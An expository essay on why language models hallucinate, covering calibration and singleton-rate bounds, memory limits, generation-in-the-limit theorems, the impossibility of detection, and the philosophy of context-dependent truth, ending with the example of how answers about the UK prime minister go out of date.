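Models have often invented references to books and articles, although few real references should be singletons, because authors and publishers advertise their work in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be poorly suited to storing references. They illustrate this kind of failure with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. A trigram model must make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of".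 The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

### Changing the singleton rate on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and then used it to generate 10,000 more. Each record listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

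This is only half the singleton rate, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns warn against using the formula to predict exact rates, since the numerical relationship varied a lot with the model's type and size and with the data.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating a few training examples so that it became overconfident about them. With T5-Small and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last part of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and the model answered direct questions about the biographies about as accurately as before.

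The right time to repeat facts depended on the model. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model might also bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the theorem's account of how singletons and calibration affect errors, at least for short, structured facts. They don't provide an estimate for a large commercial model, whose singleton rate outsiders can't measure without access to its training data.

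### After pretraining

The 19% figure depends on δ being close to zero, which is reasonable to expect of a base model. Pretraining adjusts a model to match the probabilities of its training text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together would improve the match, and pretraining should already have made such a simple change.

Experiments on related kinds of calibration are consistent with this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither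 were base models that reasoned step by step.

Developers can therefore escape the bound after pretraining by teaching the model to abstain on facts it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2024 that their theorem does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues go further and deny that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models. They blame the goal of pretraining and the way tests are scored. Later training can change that goal, and test designers can change the scoring by stating a penalty for wrong answers. They also expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should no longer imitate the probabilities of its training text.

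In practice, models have often lost calibration by becoming overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of six models. On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% but raised calibration error by 13.1%, and the standard chat format added another 2.7%. These models are no longer calibrated as the theorem assumes, but they have moved towards insisting on a wrong date as well as away from guessing.

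### Too little memory

A model can learn to abstain on unknown facts only if it can tell them apart from known ones. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that limited memory can prevent this even when the training data are perfect and include every fact. The model then only has to accept the statements it has seen and reject all others.

A doorkeeper who can remember only the guests' initials faces the same problem. He can let in every guest, but he will also let in any stranger who shares a guest's initials. Computer scientists use a similar method, called a Bloom filter, to check quickly whether an item is on a long list.

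Guo and Li study how a model should use a fixed amount of memory per fact when its confidence is scored in the usual way for training, with a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong. They prove that, when facts are rare among plausible statements, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, most falsehoods zero confidence, and the remaining falsehoods exactly the same confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, 1/2ᵇ of the falsehoods receive this high confidence.

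With ten bits per fact, the model would still assign about 0.1% of falsehoods the same confidence as facts. If 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers are genuine, that is nearly 10 billion false numbers. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that excludes those falsehoods also excludes every fact.

A different design could make fewer errors by giving up some of its knowledge. By Guo and Li's formula, a model with four bits per fact that recognises every fact must also accept about 6% of falsehoods. If it may reject half of the facts, it can accept as few as about 0.1% of falsehoods. As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, accepting none of them requires either unlimited memory or rejecting everything. A database outside the model avoids this problem because the facts no longer have to fit into the model's memory.

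Trained models came fairly close to the predicted strategy. Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the real ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers). The amount of information the model stored was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. How much this matters for a commercial model depends on how much of its memory holds arbitrary facts and how often users ask about the falsehoods it accepts.

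### Learning from true examples alone

Another result does not depend on calibration or limited memory. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) ask whether a learner that sees only true statements can avoid producing false ones. They begin with learners that must choose a model from a fixed list, and prove that avoiding false statements can be impossible even if the list has two models and one of them is nearly free of errors.

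The construction uses two huge collections of statements. Every statement in the first is true, but only a tiny fraction of those in the second are. One model writes random statements from the first collection, and another writes random statements from the second. The training data draw equally on the true statements in both, so the learner can tell the collections apart only when true statements from the second repeat. For any amount of training data, the second collection can contain enough true statements to make repeats unlikely. The learner then has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong model, whose statements are almost all false.

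A learner that isn't tied to a list can do better. It can repeat its training data, like the Rote Memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues, and never produce anything false or new. Wu and colleagues also prove that it can go beyond the data if the set of facts is known in advance to belong to a collection with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every combination. If the VC dimension is d, roughly d/ε training examples, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, are enough to keep the hallucination rate below ε with high probability. The model's output can also be as varied as the source of its training data.

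The method that achieves this may take far too long to run. It also helps little with arbitrary facts, because if each of a million private details could be true or false independently, d is at least a million. For facts that follow a pattern, d can be much smaller, but the promise holds only if the developer has assumed the right kind of pattern, and the developer can't confirm that from true examples alone.

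## Trade-off results on breadth, detection and scope

In 1967, Mark Gold described learning from true examples alone as a game, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when the learner can win. Theorists now use the same game to study language models. The learner has unlimited examples and computing time, so faster computers can't overcome any limits it still has.

### Identifying a language and generating from it

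In this game, a language is any set of strings. Theorists who apply the game to facts treat each language as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true in that world. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates that the learner knows. The adversary then shows the learner strings from that language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner sees no strings from outside the language and gets no feedback on its guesses.

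As a running example, let the candidates be sets of positive whole numbers: the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The adversary picks the multiples of 2 and shows 12 first. Gold's learner has to identify the language, which could still be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A good strategy is to guess the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. The number 2 must eventually appear, and from then on the guess will always be right. Gold called this identification in the limit.

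For most collections of languages, identification in the limit is impossible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate this with sets of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some sets start at a particular number and continue upwards, while others run forever in both directions. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail if that were the answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. Continued forever, this process lists every whole number, positive and negative, and the learner never settles on a guess.

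Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce new strings from the language. A learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24, 36 and 48, because every candidate that contains 12 also contains its multiples. The task is almost as easy when the candidates are sets of evenly spaced numbers. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can produce 11, 14 and 17, since the spacing must be 1 or 3.

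Their main theorem is that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members can be put in a list, even an endless one, and this is true of any collection in which each language has a finite description. The algorithm may produce false strings at first, but after some finite number of steps it never does again.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes how the algorithm works. At each step, the algorithm takes candidate languages that contain every example so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. After the example 12, a chain might run from the multiples of 1 to the multiples of 2 to the multiples of 12. The algorithm considers one more candidate with each step and produces a new string from the last language it has reached in the chain. Eventually the true language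 enters the chain and stays there. Every later language in the chain lies inside it, so every string the algorithm produces from then on belongs to the true language.

A system can therefore learn to produce only true statements without working out exactly which statements are true. But the learner in this game, unlike a chatbot, chooses what to talk about. If someone asked whether 14 belonged to the language, a learner that had seen only 12 would have to guess or abstain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version in which the adversary supplies the beginning of each string, but the learner may still choose any valid ending.

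### The price in breadth

If the language is the multiples of 2 and a learner has seen only 12, producing only multiples of 12 is safe but misses most of the even numbers. The table compares this strategy with three others for the same case.

| What the learner produces | Always true? | Share of the even numbers it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Any whole number | No | All |
| Even numbers | Yes | All |
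| Multiples of 12 | Yes | One in six |
| 24, 48, 96 and so on, doubling each time | Yes | Close to zero in the long run |

Producing every even number gives the best result here, but the learner can't yet rule out that the language is the multiples of 4. In that case, half of those numbers would be outside the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm often starts with languages that are too broad, so it produces false strings, and ends up generating from thinner and thinner parts of the true language. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether another algorithm could avoid it.

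Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that the answer is usually no. In their version, the examples are random samples from a distribution that gives every string in the language some probability and every other string none. They define two properties:

- A generator is consistent if, as the number of samples grows, the probability that it could produce anything false, or anything already in its training data, falls to zero.
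- A generator has breadth if, as the number of samples grows, the probability that it could produce every unseen string in the language rises to one.

If a collection is not identifiable in the limit, no generator can have both properties if a program can determine whether a given string is one the generator could produce. This condition covers a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token. If such a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would match the unseen part of the true language. A learner could then identify the language by comparing those outputs with each candidate, which contradicts the assumption. For the multiples of *i*, a learner can have both properties. If the true language is the even numbers, the learner can produce all the remaining even numbers and nothing else once 2 has turned up.

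Both definitions are strict. A generator lacks breadth if it permanently leaves out even one unseen string, and it lacks consistency if it could produce even one false string, however rarely. The theorem therefore gives no minimum error rate, unlike the calibration bounds of Kalai and Vempala. Kalavasis and colleagues also use "hallucination" more narrowly than most people do, excluding miscalculations and errors copied from the training data.

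In later work, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put all strings in a fixed order and measure breadth by the share of the first *n* strings in the true language that the algorithm ever produces. The lower density is, roughly, the lowest share that keeps recurring as *n* grows. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that achieves a lower density of at least one half for every countable collection, with only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, and these can use up the other half. The conflict between validity and breadth is therefore much milder if breadth requires only a substantial share of the true strings, rather than all of them.

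Panigrahi and colleagues also relax the requirement of validity. Their learner may make infinitely many errors, as long as the long-run share of steps with an error is at most some rate β. A learner that was wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 errors in its first million steps, but its long-run error rate would be zero. They prove that for some collections, a learner can succeed if it is allowed infinitely many errors at a rate of zero, but not if it is allowed only finitely many. They also find that for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve an error rate of β but nothing lower. In one collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a true string.

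Finitely many errors are enough for every countable collection, so this hierarchy concerns only uncountable ones, which are too large for any list, even an infinite one. For example, if infinitely many people could each have any of 365 birthdays, independently of one another, the collection of possible worlds would be uncountable, and most of those worlds would have no finite description. Real populations are finite, so the hierarchy doesn't imply a minimum error rate for any actual model. It also shows that breadth and error rate need not trade off against each other, because for some collections the learner can't cover more than a fixed share of the language, however many errors it may make.

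### Detecting hallucinations from true examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn from true examples to tell if a model hallucinates. As before, the program sees strings from the true language one at a time, but it can also check whether the model could produce any given string. At each step, it judges whether everything the model could produce is true. If the language is the multiples of 2, a good detector will eventually clear a model that produces multiples of 4 and flag one that produces multiples of 3.

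Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit. A learner that can identify the language can check more and more of the model's possible outputs against its current guess. Once the guess is right, the learner will find any false output after finitely many checks.

The proof of the converse uses a detector to identify the language. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. Suppose the true language is the multiples of 4. When the adversary shows 4, the learner can rule out the multiples of 3, because 4 is not among them. No example can rule out the multiples of 1 or of 2, because they include everything the adversary could show. But a model that produced all the multiples of 1 or of 2 would produce false strings such as 6, so the detector will eventually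 flag both. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and passes the detector, and after enough steps this will always be the right one.

Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give the multiples of *i* as a collection for which no detector exists. Guessing the multiples of the smallest number seen so far identifies the language, so by their own theorem a detector exists. The evenly spaced numbers of Kleinberg and Mullainathan are a valid example of a collection with no detector.

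The impossibility applies to judging everything a model could produce, which may be an infinite set. A detector can judge any single statement correctly in the limit by calling it false until it appears among the examples, and true from then on. But this is little use for a true statement that hasn't appeared yet, because the detector still calls it false.

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if experts also label false examples. In this version, the adversary lists every possible string, true or false, with the correct label. The detector clears the model until it finds a string labelled false that the model could produce, and then flags the model. Any falsehood the model could produce must eventually appear on the list. Kalavasis and colleagues similarly prove that false examples make consistency with breadth possible for every countable collection.

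Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is limited because the detector in the proof doesn't generalise from the labels. It flags a model only after an expert has labelled one of the falsehoods that the model could produce. The paper leaves open how many false examples a practical detector would need and whether it could cope with wrong labels.

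All of these results hold "in the limit": the verdict is right from some step onwards, but the detector may have no way of knowing when it has reached that step. With labelled examples, a flag is final because the detector has found an actual falsehood. If the list is infinite, a clean verdict is never final, because however many examples the detector has checked, the next one might be the model's only falsehood.

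Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that even with two candidate languages, such as all strings and the strings of even length, it can be impossible to say in advance how many examples a learner will need to identify the right one. The learner can identify the language in the limit by guessing "even length" until it sees a string of odd length. But if it had to give a final answer after a million examples, the adversary could show it a million strings of even length and then choose whichever language the learner had not named. Generating new strings is easier because, for any finite collection of languages, a learner can generate correctly after a fixed number of distinct examples that depends only on the collection, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also explains.

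So a company couldn't certify a product by a given date using a detector that is right only in the limit. Detectors that are right most of the time are still possible. Karbasi and colleagues cite one that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained on a model's internal states, using sentences labelled true or false.

### Floridi's conjecture on certainty and scope

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a broader trade-off that would apply to AI systems of every kind. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which can be provably correct but handles only simple sums, with GPT-4, which handles almost any text but makes mistakes. He conjectures that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system M obeys

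C(M) × S(M) ≤ k.

The quantities in the formula have the following meanings:

- C(M), the certainty, is 1 minus the system's highest probability of error on any single input.
- S(M), the scope, is K(I) + K(O), where I is the set of possible inputs and O is the set of possible outputs. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set.
- k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all systems.

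A system that is always right has certainty 1, so its scope could not exceed k. Floridi says that the conjecture is unproved and that, if forced to choose, he would expect it to be an "empirical regularity". He supports it with several older results, including the undecidability of the halting problem and theorems showing that no learning algorithm is best at every task. These results make the general idea plausible, but they don't imply the formula.

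*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproves the formula as published for both common versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where every program must mark its own end, every description is at least one bit long, so the scope is always at least 2. If a system is always right, the product is also at least 2, which is more than k.

For the version without end markers, Immediato constructs a system that always matches its specification and has a set of outputs so irregular that its shortest description exceeds any chosen length. Irregular inputs would also work. For example, a program could store 1,000 randomly chosen 20-digit numbers and report whether each is odd or even. It would never be wrong, but the shortest description of its inputs would typically take more than 50,000 bits. A larger k wouldn't fix the formula, because someone could always make the list longer.

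Floridi could object that such a program is not "sufficiently expressive". He uses this phrase to exclude trivial devices with very restricted domains, but he does not define it formally. Immediato replies that a definition strict enough to exclude his counterexamples would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture.

The definitions of certainty and scope cause further problems. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, its probability of error on each input is either 0 or 1. Its certainty is then 1 if it is always right and 0 if it makes even one mistake, so certainty cannot be traded gradually for scope. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of scope, because it depends on how irregular a set is rather than how large or varied. A short program can list every possible text of up to a million characters, so the input set of a chatbot that accepts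 all of them has a much lower complexity than the 1,000 random numbers.

An earlier reply, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025), raised two practical objections. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers could not check whether a real system obeys the formula. The formula also treats certainty as a property of the machine alone, although in practice reliability depends on how people use and supervise it.

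The disproof does little to weaken Floridi's informal idea, because a table of stored answers does not have both provable correctness and broad abilities. His practical advice doesn't depend on the formula either. He suggests combining a small, verified component with learned components that handle a wider range of inputs, such as a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images in a self-driving car. Provable correctness is possible in closed domains such as formal proof, and the conjecture does not show how far those domains can expand.

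### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers proofs rather than a conjecture, but the proofs concern a special sense of "hallucination". Karpowicz pictures a model as an auction in which its internal components, each with some knowledge, compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

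- Truthful reporting: the components report their knowledge accurately.
- Conservation of semantic information: the combined answer is no more confident than the components' contributions justify.
- Participation: every relevant component contributes.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz gives three theorems about when these properties conflict, each with its own way of accounting for the components' contributions. He doesn't claim that they describe the same underlying mechanism.

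The auction theorem applies when all the components of a neural network hold some relevant fact and compete to assert it. It relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which shows that payments that reward people for honesty cannot in general both produce the best overall outcome and add up to zero. "Conservation" here means that the payments add up to zero, so the result depends on treating the components as bidders with private knowledge and payments of their own.

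The forecasting theorem applies when components give different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. Suppose one component gives it 90%, another gives it 40%, and the model averages them to get 65%. A common penalty for a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. The components' penalties are about 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51, but the combined forecast's penalty is only 0.43. This kind of difference disappears if the components agree on the probability. Karpowicz interprets it as extra confidence that the components did not supply. But the combined forecast is less confident than one of its components, and its penalty is below their average because averaging has helped the model predict the right word.

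The transformer theorem concerns the type of neural network behind most language models, which adds up scores from its components and converts the totals into probabilities. The gap in this theorem is the sum of the components' separate penalties minus the penalty for the combined answer, and it is always positive. Suppose a model has to choose between two words, and none of its components favours either. The model gives each word a probability of 50%, the most uncertain answer possible. If an analyst divides the model into two components, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the analyst divides it into three, the gap is about 1.39, although the model's answer is the same.

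Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries and that it can't show whether an answer is supported. He also writes that the theorems don't prove that an answer must be false or that every model or query must fail. An answer can be a "hallucination" in his sense and still be correct.

Karpowicz's opening example also shows how much depends on how the best answer is defined. A user asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has information about their trade negotiations but not about the outcome. It could invent an agreement that cut tariffs by 15%, or report the negotiations and add that it doesn't know how they ended. Karpowicz agrees that the second reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge. Its only fault is that the user may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

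## How the truth of a sentence depends on context and time

The proofs described so far start from a fixed set of correct answers, such as a function that gives one output for every question or a language that consists of true statements. Ordinary language rarely provides such a set, because the truth of a sentence can depend on who says it and when. "I am hungry" may be true when Mary says it and false when John does, and "The shop is open" may be true at noon and false at midnight. Philosophers of language agree about simple cases like these but disagree about how far the dependence on context extends. Their disagreement matters for guarantees because people usually leave most of the context out of their questions.

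### Standing meaning and content

The best-known account is the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989), which studies indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" that refer to different things on different occasions. If Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday" and you repeat his words the next day, you and he have said different things. Yet you both used "I" and "yesterday" with their ordinary meanings, so what each of you said must depend on more than those meanings.

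Kaplan calls the standing meaning of an expression its character. This is the rule that competent speakers know, for example that "I" refers to the speaker or writer. What somebody says by using a sentence on a particular occasion is its content, which philosophers also call a proposition. Getting from words to truth takes two steps:

1. The character and the context together determine the content. The context includes the speaker, the time and the place. If Mary says "I was insulted yesterday" on 5 March, the content is that someone insulted Mary on 4 March.
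2. The content and the facts together determine whether what she said is true.

The sentence "I do not exist" shows why Kaplan separates the steps. It is false whenever anyone says it, because the speaker must exist to say it. But what the speaker says could have been true, since he or she might never have been born. The context determines whom the sentence is about, and we need to know that before we can ask in which circumstances it would be true.

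Indexicals differ from ambiguous words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains that "bank" has a few separate meanings, while "you" has one meaning but can refer to anybody.

Kaplan also discusses the answering machine message "I am not here now", which callers hear after it was recorded. They take "now" to mean the time of playback, not the time of recording. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about "the latest Summer Olympics" means the latest at the time of asking, whatever "latest" meant to the people who wrote the chatbot's training text.

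### Context that the words leave out

Context also affects the truth of sentences that contain no obvious indexical. Suppose someone clearing up after a party says "Every bottle is empty". She means every bottle at the party, so a full bottle in a shop across the road doesn't make her wrong. Donaldson and Lepore give a similar example in *Context-Sensitivity*, in which a man looks into his cupboard and reports that all the peaches are rotten. Nobody takes him to mean every peach in the world. Philosophers call the range of things such a speaker has in mind the domain, and speakers seldom state it.

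The standards for applying a word also vary with context. Donaldson and Lepore describe a woman who picks out the lightest bicycle in a shop as a present for her niece and says that it isn't heavy. At the post office, which charges by the kilogram, she complains that it is heavy. Both remarks seem true, although the bicycle's weight hasn't changed.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin says that "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He calls the sentence a rough description and thinks it is a mistake to insist that it is either true or false, though one could conclude instead that it is true by the general's standard and false by the geographer's.

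Charles Travis goes further in *Occasion-Sensitivity* (2008), where he argues that the meaning of words never determines by itself what would make a sentence true. In his most famous example, a woman called Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She paints them green and says that the leaves are green now, which seems true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia tells him that the leaves on her tree are green, and this seems false, though the leaves haven't changed since her first remark.

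Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, points out that Pia says "now" only in her first remark, so the example doesn't strictly show that one sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another. Another of Travis's stories keeps the wording the same. Odile says "There's milk in the refrigerator" when the only milk is a puddle at the bottom. Travis judges the sentence false if she says it to a man staring sadly at his black coffee, but true if she says it to a man who claims to have just cleaned the refrigerator.

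Hansen also wonders how far readers are following Travis's verdicts. He and Emmanuel Chemla tested a different example, in which Austin imagines driving over a child's go-cart in a hurry and concludes that he did it intentionally but not deliberately. Some participants read a version of this conclusion, some read the reverse, and some read only the story. Reversing the conclusion reversed participants' reactions, and those who had read only the story didn't agree with Austin. Hansen believes better-designed versions of Travis's examples can answer these doubts. Until they do, the painted leaves are better evidence that context can affect a colour word than that it affects nearly every word.

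Arithmetic seems to be an exception even for Travis. Hansen cites Zoltán Szabó's observation that if somebody says "The number is even" about the number four, no special scenario makes it false.

### Three separate claims

It is easy to slide from examples like these to the idea that truth is relative. Philosophers distinguish three claims, and only one of them is relativism about truth:

- Context-sensitivity: the same words can express different propositions in different contexts.
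- Temporalism: a single proposition can be true at one time and false at another. Eternalists deny this.
- Relativism about truth: what somebody said on a single occasion can be true as one person assesses it and false as another does.

The sentence "I am hungry" is context-sensitive. Mary and John say different things when they use it, and each of those things is simply true or false.

Kaplan illustrates the dispute between temporalists and eternalists with the sentence "I am writing", as he might use it at 10 a.m. on 26 March 1977. Eternalists think it expresses the proposition that Kaplan is writing at 10 a.m. on that day, which, if true, stays true forever. Temporalists think it expresses only the proposition that Kaplan is writing, which was true that morning and became false when he stopped.

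Kaplan gives a technical reason for leaving the time out of a sentence's content. After a phrase such as "it will be the case that", we evaluate the rest of the sentence at a different time. If the rest already has a date built in, changing the time makes no difference. He also asks why the traditional view builds in the time but not the possible world, since "I am writing" could equally be short for "I am actually writing now".

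Eternalists can reply that dated propositions better explain when people agree or disagree. Suppose Ann said in 2025, "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister," and Bob says in November 2026, "Keir Starmer is not the UK prime minister." The eternalist can easily explain why they aren't disagreeing, since their remarks concern different times. A temporalist has to add that people disagree only if their claims conflict at the same time.

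A chatbot's users don't need to choose between temporalism and eternalism, because on both views the answer "Keir Starmer" is wrong in November 2026. A temporalist would say that a proposition that was once true has become false, and an eternalist would say that the same words now express a different proposition, which is false.

The standard example of relativism uses the word "might". Suppose Joe doesn't know where Susan is and says "Susan might be in Boston". Jane, who has just seen Susan in Paris, overhears him. If Joe meant only that Boston was consistent with what he knew, he was right. A relativist such as John MacFarlane holds instead that the truth of Joe's remark depends on what the person assessing it knows, so it is false as Jane assesses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar theories about "tasty" and "fun", in which the truth of sentences using these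 words depends on the standards of taste of the person judging them.

Contextualists and relativists can disagree about whether a hedged answer is true. If a chatbot tells a user that a rash might be an allergy, and a doctor has already ruled that out, a contextualist could call the answer true relative to the chatbot's information, while a relativist could say that the doctor is right to call it false. But relativism needs a separate argument for each word, so relativism about "might" doesn't imply relativism about who holds an office or what year a war ended.

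### Tomorrow's sea battle

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle discusses a problem with statements about the future. Suppose one person says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and another says that there won't. If one of them is already right, it seems nothing anyone does tonight can change the outcome. On the usual reading, Aristotle avoids this conclusion by holding that neither statement is true or false yet, although it is already certain that there either will or won't be a battle.

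Many philosophers answer that the argument confuses truth with inevitability. The admirals may still be free to decide, and if they choose to fight, the prediction was true all along, though nobody could have known it. According to MacFarlane's relativism, the prediction is neither true nor false as we assess it today, but after a battle we can rightly look back and say it was true.

How to score a system's answer to "Who will be prime minister in January 2030?" depends on whether a definite answer is already true or false when given. If it is, an examiner can wait for the outcome. If it is neither, even an answer that turns out to be right was not true when the system gave it, so a promise that every definite answer is true when given would require the system to abstain. A promise of calibrated probabilities avoids this problem because it can be checked using only how often the predicted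 events eventually occur.

### Minimal meanings

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defend minimalism, the view that context-sensitivity in language is limited to a short list of obvious cases, such as "I", "this" and "today". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that "Mary is tall" always expresses the proposition that Mary is tall, with no comparison group. A speaker usually conveys something more, such as that Mary is tall for a philosopher, but Cappelen and Lepore attribute this to the speaker and not to the sentence.

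They support this with a test based on reporting other people's words. If Smith says "I am hungry", Jones can't report this as "Smith said that I am hungry". But if Smith says "George is rich", Jones can report "Smith said that George is rich" without asking what standard of wealth Smith had in mind. The test suggests that "I" is context-sensitive and "rich" isn't.

Other tests give different results. Donaldson and Lepore imagine that John and Herman each say "It's raining" about a different place. We can report that both said it was raining, which suggests that the sentence is not context-sensitive. But it would be odd to report that they agree that it is raining, which suggests that the sentence is context-sensitive. Some philosophers prefer the agreement test because two people can agree only if they accept the same proposition.

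Minimalism would make it easier to assign one truth value to each sentence, but often not the one users want. Kent Bach and Scott Soames, for example, think that a sentence beginning "Every student" is literally about every student in the universe. If "Every bottle is empty" is treated similarly, it is false as long as there is a full bottle anywhere. A chatbot that judged sentences by this literal meaning would have to tell the woman clearing up after the party that she was wrong.

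Minimalism does not remove the problem of time either. Donaldson and Lepore note that most theorists treat tense as context-sensitive, and Lepore and Cappelen explicitly set tense aside in a paper defending the traditional picture of meaning.

### Eternal sentences

Another way to deal with context is to write it into the sentence. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine called a sentence "eternal" if its truth value stays the same over time and from speaker to speaker. A writer turns an ordinary sentence into an eternal one by replacing "I" with a name, "here" with a place and the present tense with a date.

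Kaplan's example of an eternal sentence is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077". It expresses the same proposition no matter who says it or when, and he remarks that such sentences are useful to people who want to leave historical records. The proposition could still be false, because a baby born in December 1977 would be only 99 at the start of 2077, and many people live longer than that.

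The sentence also isn't quite as complete as it looks. "By 2077" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and someone who dies in June 2077 would be a counterexample on only one of these readings. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan calls "The Queen of England in 1973" an eternal term. Strictly speaking, England had had no queen of its own since 1707, when it united with Scotland to form Great Britain. Readers know whom he means because they read the phrase loosely.

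Contextualists such as Travis generalise this point. Suppose Pia tries to prevent confusion by saying that her leaves are "green on the surface". The botanist might ask whether the paint counts as part of the surface. If she says "naturally green" instead, he could ask about a leaf that grew green and has since turned brown. Each word she adds to settle one question can raise another. According to Hansen, Travis holds that no finite list of contextual features can replace the judgment of a reasonable person who understands the occasion.

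Donaldson and Lepore object that this position undermines itself. Travis explains that Pia's words are true if the leaves count as green on the occasion when she speaks. But that is a general rule linking a sentence's truth to its context, which radical contextualists say we can't have. The word "green" in Travis's own explanation also ought to depend on the context in which he was writing, yet he uses it to talk about every other context.

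The objection somewhat weakens the claim that no general rule exists. It is less helpful to anyone who has to apply the rule, because a programmer can't work out from "true if the leaves count as green" what counts as green to a botanist. Someone could always raise a further question, but not every further question needs an answer. If Pia tells the botanist that her leaves are brown under a coat of green paint, he knows all he needs to. A few words often make a sentence specific enough for a particular purpose, though it may be impossible to make it fully specific for every possible reader.

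### Who is the UK prime minister?

The true answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" was Keir Starmer throughout 2025 and Andy Burnham in November 2026. AP's *The Latest* (2026) puts Starmer's time in office at two years. Burnham took over on 20 July 2026 and was the seventh prime minister in ten years, as Schumacher (2026) notes in *UK*. At that rate, an answer stored without a date would go out of date about every 20 months.

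Adding a year to the question removes the ambiguity for 2025 but not for 2026, when two people held the office. A full date is enough for every day except 20 July. Frayer (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* that Starmer went to Buckingham Palace that day to tender his resignation to the King, and that Burnham followed shortly afterwards. To get a single answer for that date, the question has to include a time of day and a time zone.

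The word "resigned" could also mislead. Outlook India (2026) reported that Starmer had resigned as prime minister on 22 June and would stay on as caretaker until his party chose a successor. Here "resigned" meant that he had announced his departure, not that he had left. The report was accurate, but someone who read only that he had resigned might conclude that the office was vacant for four weeks.

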